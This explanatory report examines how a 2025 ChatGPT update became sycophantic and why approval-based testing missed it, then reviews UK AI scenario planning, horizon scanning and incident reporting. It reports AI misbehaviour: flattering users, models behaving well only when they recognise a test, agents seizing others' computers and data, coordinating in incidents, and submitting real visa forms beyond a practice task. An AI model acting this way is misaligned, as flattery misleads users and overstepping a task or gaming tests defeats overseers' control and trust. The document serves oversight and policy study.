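OpenAI therefore only needed to notice that this update made a known kind of harm more likely. Someone who worked through the changes in training, as in FMEA, could have asked what a thumbs-up might reward besides a good answer. Flattery is an obvious possibility, and the published research supported it. They could then have compared how the old and new versions responded to bad ideas.

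OpenAI had research projects on related problems, including emotional reliance, but had not made them part of its release process. Adding sycophancy to a risk taxonomy would not have helped unless someone had also written a test for it.

### Why approval could not reveal the harm

A thumbs-up records how someone feels just after reading a response, so it is useful for detecting things people dislike immediately, such as rudeness or code that doesn't run. But suppose ChatGPT tells a woman that her plan to leave her job and open a café is brilliant. She clicks the thumbs-up and returns the next day with more questions. If the café fails a year later, the flattery that misled her will still have improved both ChatGPT's ratings and OpenAI's figures for returning users.

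A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, because more people would have enjoyed the flattery. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used the same kind of rating to judge it in the test, so a good result was likely whether the answers were better or only more pleasing.

More return visits don't necessarily mean that an update is good for people, either. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use it more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use was the cause.

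Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In an A/B test with 10,000 typical users, that would be seven people. If the update made all seven worse, the average result would still depend almost entirely on the other 9,993.

Many users did object once everyone had the update, perhaps because they could see one another's conversations. Someone who believes ChatGPT's praise for their own idea may doubt it after seeing ChatGPT praise another user's idea for a café that serves soggy cereal.

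### Mental health in the standard tests

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many users showed signs of three problems. It also compared two versions of GPT-5 on conversations chosen to be difficult. GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August.

| Problem | Share of weekly users | Acceptable responses, August version | Acceptable responses, October version |
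|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

Emotional reliance here means an attachment to the model that may interfere with a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so Platformer calculated that the percentages represented about 560,000 people for the first problem and 1.2 million for each of the others. Some people may be in more than one group.

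The estimates do not show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because people also experience psychosis and suicidal thoughts without using a chatbot. They also date from after GPT-5's release, so they cannot measure the effects of the April update.

Rare conditions are also hard to count. Suppose 500 of every million users show signs of psychosis, and a detector finds 400 of them but wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, or about 300 people. It would flag about 700 users in total and put the rate at 0.07% instead of 0.05%. More than two fifths of those flagged would be false positives, and the detector would miss 100 real cases. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives and that its estimates may change significantly.

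OpenAI's standard tests already covered suicide and self-harm. The company added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies for future models. These tests still involve judgement, since the clinicians who rated the responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Unlike thumbs-up ratings, though, they can identify a harmful response even if the user enjoyed it.

### The lawsuits

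Fortune (2025) reports that seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 claimed OpenAI had knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. The lawsuits concern GPT-4o generally, not only the April update.

In February 2026 a California court coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most make claims of product liability, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, which would protect it from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families reply that design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy before safety, are product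 defects.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on 14 October, and Florida had sued in June. The eight states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). These are allegations, and OpenAI's published account describes the sycophancy as an unintended result of training.

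The lawsuits could affect how companies handle warnings. If plaintiffs can use an internal warning as evidence of what a company knew, managers may prefer that employees not put warnings in writing. But a company that investigates a warning and records what it did has evidence in its own defence.

### Testing for sycophancy in 2026

Developers can now choose from several sycophancy tests. These measure different behaviours, since a model could stick to its correct answers and still praise a user's terrible plan. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three tests. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The test by Perez and colleagues measures how often it agrees with the user's opinions. ELEPHANT measures excessive protection of the user's self-image, which is closest to what went wrong in April 2025.

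*Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites evidence that scores on sycophancy tests change substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. It also cites a concern that developers usually rely on automated judges without checking whether people would call the same responses sycophantic.

*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) tested six models and found that telling them not to be sycophantic helped only moderately and sometimes backfired. Teaching them to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite reduced sycophancy to almost zero on the study's own measure. The models still responded to genuine evidence, which matters because a model that never changes its answers would also score well on a test of resistance to pressure.

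### How much a tester's unease should count

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give spot checks more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and explain the known limitations of small updates. It did not specify how strong a warning must be to block a launch.

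An early warning without numbers behind it is often called a weak signal. Invented figures can show how such a warning might compare with a good A/B result. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 updates are too sycophantic. In A/B tests, users like 90 of those, because people enjoy flattery, and 540 of the other 900. Of the 630 updates that users like, 14% are too sycophantic, slightly more than the 10% of all updates.

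Now suppose that testers feel uneasy about 70% of sycophantic updates and 20% of the others, whether or not users like the update. Of the updates that users like, 63 sycophantic ones and 108 others would make the testers uneasy, so 37% of these 171 updates would be sycophantic. Most of the warnings would be false alarms, but a delay that would expose the fault is worthwhile if a bad release would do more than 2.7 times as much damage as the delay.

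A company can often turn a vague warning into a measurement. A tester who thinks a model is too agreeable could give the old and new versions the same 50 bad business plans and count how many each endorses. This would be much less disruptive than delaying every update that someone dislikes.

People other than testers should also be able to raise concerns. In March 2025, a month before the update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, not psychological distress. Staff who read users' messages need a way to reach the people who approve releases, and a Slack channel is not enough because no one is obliged to answer. A release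 form could list every unresolved concern, who decided to launch anyway, and why.

False alarms delay improvements that would benefit users, and if testers object to every release, managers will stop listening. A company can keep a record of past warnings and what happened after each one to see how often its testers are right.

A company can also lose users by being cautious. Some people found GPT-5 cold because it was less validating. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A manager with that target has a reason to trust A/B test results over a tester's warning, so someone else should have the final say on whether the warning delays a launch.

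## The British government's scenarios for AI in 2030

Researchers had studied sycophancy for years before an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter its users. Governments also have to prepare for risks that hardly anyone has studied, and they look for early signs of them through horizon scanning. In 2023 the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises British ministers, also wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030.

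GO-Science prepared the scenarios for the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A short version appeared that October in the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI*. The full version, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish it until April 2025.

### Horizon scanning, step by step

The UK government's *Futures toolkit edition 2* explains how civil servants can run a scan. Suppose a team had started one in spring 2023. It would first set the scope with a question, such as how AI agents might affect public safety by 2030. Without a clear question, scanners easily end up following their own interests.

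The team then gathers signals. The toolkit suggests starting with up to ten people from different backgrounds, who look beyond their usual reading to foreign newspapers, researchers' blogs and social media. If ten people each write a page a week, the team has 60 pages after six weeks. One page might describe AutoGPT, a 2023 program designed to complete whole tasks by itself. It often got stuck in a loop, and its users' claims of success were hard to verify.

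The scanner also fills in the template from the UK government's *Horizon Scanning* (2024), rating the possible impact and the certainty of the outcome from 1 to 5 each and estimating how soon the impact might come. AutoGPT might get a 5 for impact and a 2 for certainty. Under the toolkit's instructions, scanners include ideas that seem irrelevant at first, so the team has to filter the pages later.

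Next, the team removes duplicates and groups the remaining pages by theme. AutoGPT looks like a clumsy toy on its own, but grouped with pages about chatbots that can read email and models that write software, it is part of a larger change in which AI acts instead of only answering questions.

The team then places each theme on a grid by impact and likelihood. Unlike a team that uses FMEA, it does not multiply the two scores, so an improbable disaster stays separate from a frequent nuisance. Finally, it chooses four to eight themes to report and watch, including some that are unlikely but would have a large impact. To watch AI agents, for example, it could check every few months how long a task they can complete without help.

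### From five uncertainties to five futures

To build scenarios, analysts also need to know which changes are uncertain. Civil Service Quarterly's *Horizon scanning helping policy makers in an uncertain world* (2016) recommends sorting the forces behind change by impact and uncertainty. Important changes that are almost certain, such as further improvement in AI models, belong in every scenario, while important changes that could go either way vary between scenarios.

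With help from more than 70 experts, GO-Science listed 27 uncertainties and sorted them into five groups: what AI can do, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. It then described two extreme outcomes for each group. For access, a few large companies control the best models at one extreme, and anyone can run them at the other.

Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. To remove the incoherent ones, GO-Science checked all 40 pairs of outcomes from different uncertainties. Ruling out a single pair, such as very unsafe AI in very wide use, would remove eight combinations. GO-Science cut the list to 13, and experts voted for the five that seemed most varied and interesting. GO-Science then wrote a story for each and scored it from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on measures such as access, where a high score means that powerful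 models are openly available.

| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source developers build powerful agents, which cause accidents and help attackers | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Reliable, specialised systems replace many workers, and the public turns against AI | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
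| AI "Wild West" | Many companies and states offer moderately capable systems, and the authorities can't keep up with fraud | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A large company sells a system so general that nobody can test it fully | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slow, and investors lose interest | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

GO-Science left new government policies out of the scenarios so that departments could use the scenarios to test their own. For example, a department might propose licensing companies that train very large models. This would work in Knife's Edge, where one company controls the system that causes concern. It would leave most of the danger unaddressed in Unpredictable Advanced AI, because anyone can download and alter the models. The department would learn that it also needs rules for people who modify models.

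This choice made the scenarios gloomier. Most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action, so GO-Science included no mostly favourable scenario.

### What a fair test looks like

Unlike the experts who forecast an AI-assisted epidemic, GO-Science gave its scenarios no probabilities, so nobody can score them for accuracy in the usual way. Counting the details that came true would overstate their accuracy, because AI advances rapidly in one scenario and stalls in another, and almost any event would match at least one of the scenarios.

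A fairer test is whether the five scenarios together allowed for what happened, and whether a policy that worked in all five would have worked in reality. The scenarios also include 15 turning points that GO-Science placed in 2025, which are easier to check. GO-Science published the report in April 2025 but apparently did not revise it with hindsight. In the text, Sweden is still expected to join NATO soon, though it joined in March 2024.

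Two later documents help with the comparison. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced the first set in June 2026. In September, the minister for AI described that summer's incidents to Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

| Assumption in the first set | Scenario | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In the late 2020s, agents do damage while pursuing their tasks | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Came early, in summer 2026 |
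| Near 2030, a system works on one task for days or weeks | Knife's Edge | Came early: agents were working for hours or days |
| Near 2030, testers can't tell whether a system behaves well only because it recognises a test | Knife's Edge | Came early: UK AISI had this problem in 2026 |
| In 2025, cheap and capable AI from authoritarian states goes on sale worldwide | AI "Wild West" | Came on time: China's DeepSeek released a low-cost model in January 2025 |
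| In 2025, investors withdraw and cause a brief financial crisis | AI Disappoints | Did not happen: the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025 |
| In 2025, conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Did not happen in 2025 |
| In the mid-2020s, developers turn from general systems to specialised ones | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Did not happen: general-purpose agents improved fastest |
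| In the late 2020s, open-source developers overtake the largest companies | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Has not happened: a few large companies still lead |

What the last row describes may still happen, as may the job losses and AI-assisted biological plots that the stories place around 2030. But agents have improved quickly. According to GO-Science, the length of the software tasks that the best models could complete about half the time grew from roughly four minutes of human work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

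The scenarios were more accurate about how agents would misbehave than about whose agents would do so. In the scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI, agents take over other people's data and computers because they put the task first. The agents behind the summer's incidents behaved in much the same way, and in one case hundreds of them coordinated over several days, Narayan reported. But they ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which control access to them, rather than on open-source models.

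In the table of scores, all three scenarios with tightly controlled access score 4 or 5 for safety, and both scenarios with open access score 1 or 2. No scenario combines capable AI, controlled access and poor safety, the combination behind the summer's incidents. A department that relied on the scores could have concluded that AI is safe as long as a few large companies control it. Knife's Edge scores 4 for safety, but its story partly makes up for this by describing fears that the system could get around its safeguards.

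Open models are dangerous too, but the best evidence so far is a demonstration. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes University of Toronto research in which publicly available models powered a worm, a program that copies itself from device to device. The worm changed its strategy as it spread.

None of the five stories mentions sexual images made without consent, the harm for which Grok became notorious. The report lists AI companions as a possible cure for loneliness, but nobody in the stories becomes emotionally dependent on them. Most of the harm in the stories happens after a model's release, whereas all the incidents Narayan described happened during testing or development.

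### The replacement scenarios

The June 2026 scenarios correct several of these weaknesses. Take-Off, which replaces Knife's Edge, has a safety score of 1 instead of 4, so the set now includes capable, closed and unsafe AI. A new scenario, Augmented Growth, describes a fairly good outcome, in which countries agree on safety standards and AI mostly helps workers. In Slow Burn, which replaces AI Disappoints, many young people depend on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance.

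GO-Science no longer considers it likely that AI will simply disappoint. Even in the Slow Burn scenario, AI writes nearly all code by 2030. Slow Burn still scores 1 for capability because the new scale starts from AI's abilities in 2026, so the old and new scores can't be compared directly. Small differences between scores also mean little, since Slow Burn's access score is 2 in the report's annex but 3 in the scenario itself.

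The new scenarios also became outdated quickly. In Slow Burn, which is set in 2030, agents surprise their users by deleting emails or documents. A month after GO-Science published the scenario, it became public that OpenAI's models had broken into another company.

### An older set of warnings

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues published in February 2018, offers a longer record. Its 26 contributors, from universities, campaign groups, think tanks and OpenAI, looked about five years ahead and considered only deliberate misuse. These are five of their main expectations.

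| Expectation in 2018 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| AI makes it cheap to tailor an attack to each victim | In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations, with ransom demands written for each |
| Criminals impersonate people with artificial voices and faces | In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee joined a video call with fake colleagues |
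| AI automates hacking | In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-backed group had used Claude for most of the work in a spying campaign |
| Governments use AI to watch their critics | In 2025 OpenAI found evidence of a Chinese surveillance tool that used AI |
| Terrorists attack with autonomous drones or swarms of them | Armies use drones with growing autonomy, notably in Ukraine, but there is little evidence of terrorists using swarms |

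Four of the five expectations proved broadly right. Most of the evidence for this dates from after the five-year period, although criminals used a cloned voice for fraud as early as 2019. The 2018 group therefore tended to expect misuse too soon, while GO-Science expected misbehaving agents too late, so a government can't correct both errors by moving every date in the same direction.

The expectations were also broad, which made them more likely to come true. The 2018 report came out a few months before OpenAI's first GPT model, and its contributors did not foresee that a single general-purpose chatbot would help with several of these attacks. A police force could have used the report to start training staff to verify callers' identities, but not to learn which product to watch.

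### Watching for signals now

A scenario report takes months to write, so governments also need evidence that they can update more often. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models directly. For its first two years, it shared its results mainly with the government and AI companies. In December 2025 it published its first overview of trends, which it says drew on tests of more than 30 models. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (AISI, 2025) lists the subjects, which include cybersecurity, biology, autonomous behaviour and the strength of safeguards.

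Narayan cites a later result from these tests, published in May 2026. The length of the cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were ahead of that trend. At that rate, the length grows eightfold in 15 months, which is how long it took for the first scenarios to be published.

In October 2026 AISI said that risks were emerging earlier, while companies were still developing their models. If so, anyone who waits for a product launch or news report will notice some dangers too late. The first signs may appear only in a company's own records, which government scanners usually can't see.

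The International AI Safety Report covers more ground but appears less often. It grew out of the 2023 summit (Government Transformation, *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*). Between the first two annual editions, its experts published two shorter updates because the evidence was changing quickly. They summarise the science and make no specific policy recommendations (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025, *Second key update*). This probably makes it easier for countries that disagree about policy to accept the findings, but it leaves each government to decide how to respond.

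Incident databases record harm that has already happened, and analysts search them for early signs of something larger. Their totals are not sound evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous or safer, because they include only the incidents that somebody noticed and reported. Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. The number of people using ChatGPT each week roughly quadrupled between mid-2024 and late 2025. If incidents had grown as fast, there would have been more than 900 in 2025. A reader could therefore conclude that AI became more dangerous because incidents rose, or that it became safer because they rose more slowly than use.

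Reports can also arrive late. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice version of an American government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real one, and in May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The public learned of this in October, so anyone who searched a public database in September would have found nothing about it.

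Laws that require companies to report incidents have so far closed only part of this gap. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, victims and government testers. Californian officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. Matias and Zhang add that reporting by frontier developers alone would miss open models and the many agents that other people build.

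### Does anyone act on the results?

Critics of horizon scanning say that it produces lists nobody acts on, and the British government's history gives them some support. The *Review of Cross-Government Horizon Scanning* (2012) found that about 20 departments and agencies scanned regularly but had no agreed definition of horizon scanning. Earlier reviews had tried to make the practice part of how government operates, without lasting success.

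GO-Science reports that departments have used the 2023 scenarios widely to test policies and that the scenarios remain in regular demand. This shows that policymakers read them, but a department can hold a workshop on a scenario without changing its policy.

AISI is a better example of action, since it grew out of commitments made at the summit for which GO-Science wrote the scenarios. But the government had already announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced models in April 2023, so it might well have created AISI without the scenarios. More recently, the government has committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other on responding to incidents involving agents. Narayan presented this spending as part of the response to AI's growing abilities and that summer's incidents, and did not mention the scenarios.

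*Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. Several correspond to things that GO-Science had advised policymakers to consider almost three years earlier, in its first scenario report.

| GO-Science's advice, January 2024 | Gap that MPs found, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make sure developers can recall and contain a model before anyone needs them to | The government can't halt a model's deployment, and controls on models before release are too weak |
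| Consider ways to track, control or shut down powerful open models after release | Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse are insufficient |
| Find ways to evaluate models that are too general to test completely | The government has no legal right to examine models, and nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims |

Britain foresaw these risks, but its means of regulating them were limited. The committee notes that AISI is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also found that no single body coordinates AI regulation.

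Ministers hesitated to legislate because they wanted the economic benefits of AI, most leading developers are outside Britain, and a law written in 2024 could have been designed for the wrong kind of model. Voluntary cooperation also gave AISI early access to many models. The argument for waiting is weaker for problems that already had a known remedy. Narayan told Parliament that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents.

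Parliament seems to have responded faster to incidents than to scenarios. On 4 September 2026, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the minister in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the attack on Hugging Face. The business committee began hearing evidence in October, with testimony from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and published its list of ten gaps five weeks later.

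A government could get more from scanning by deciding in advance what each signal should trigger. The UK government toolkit already advises teams to plan how they will use their findings before they start. For the worm, a team could specify that if AISI finds that a freely available model can spread a worm across well-defended networks, a named minister has 30 days to publish a response. The minister might decide to do nothing, but would have to explain why.
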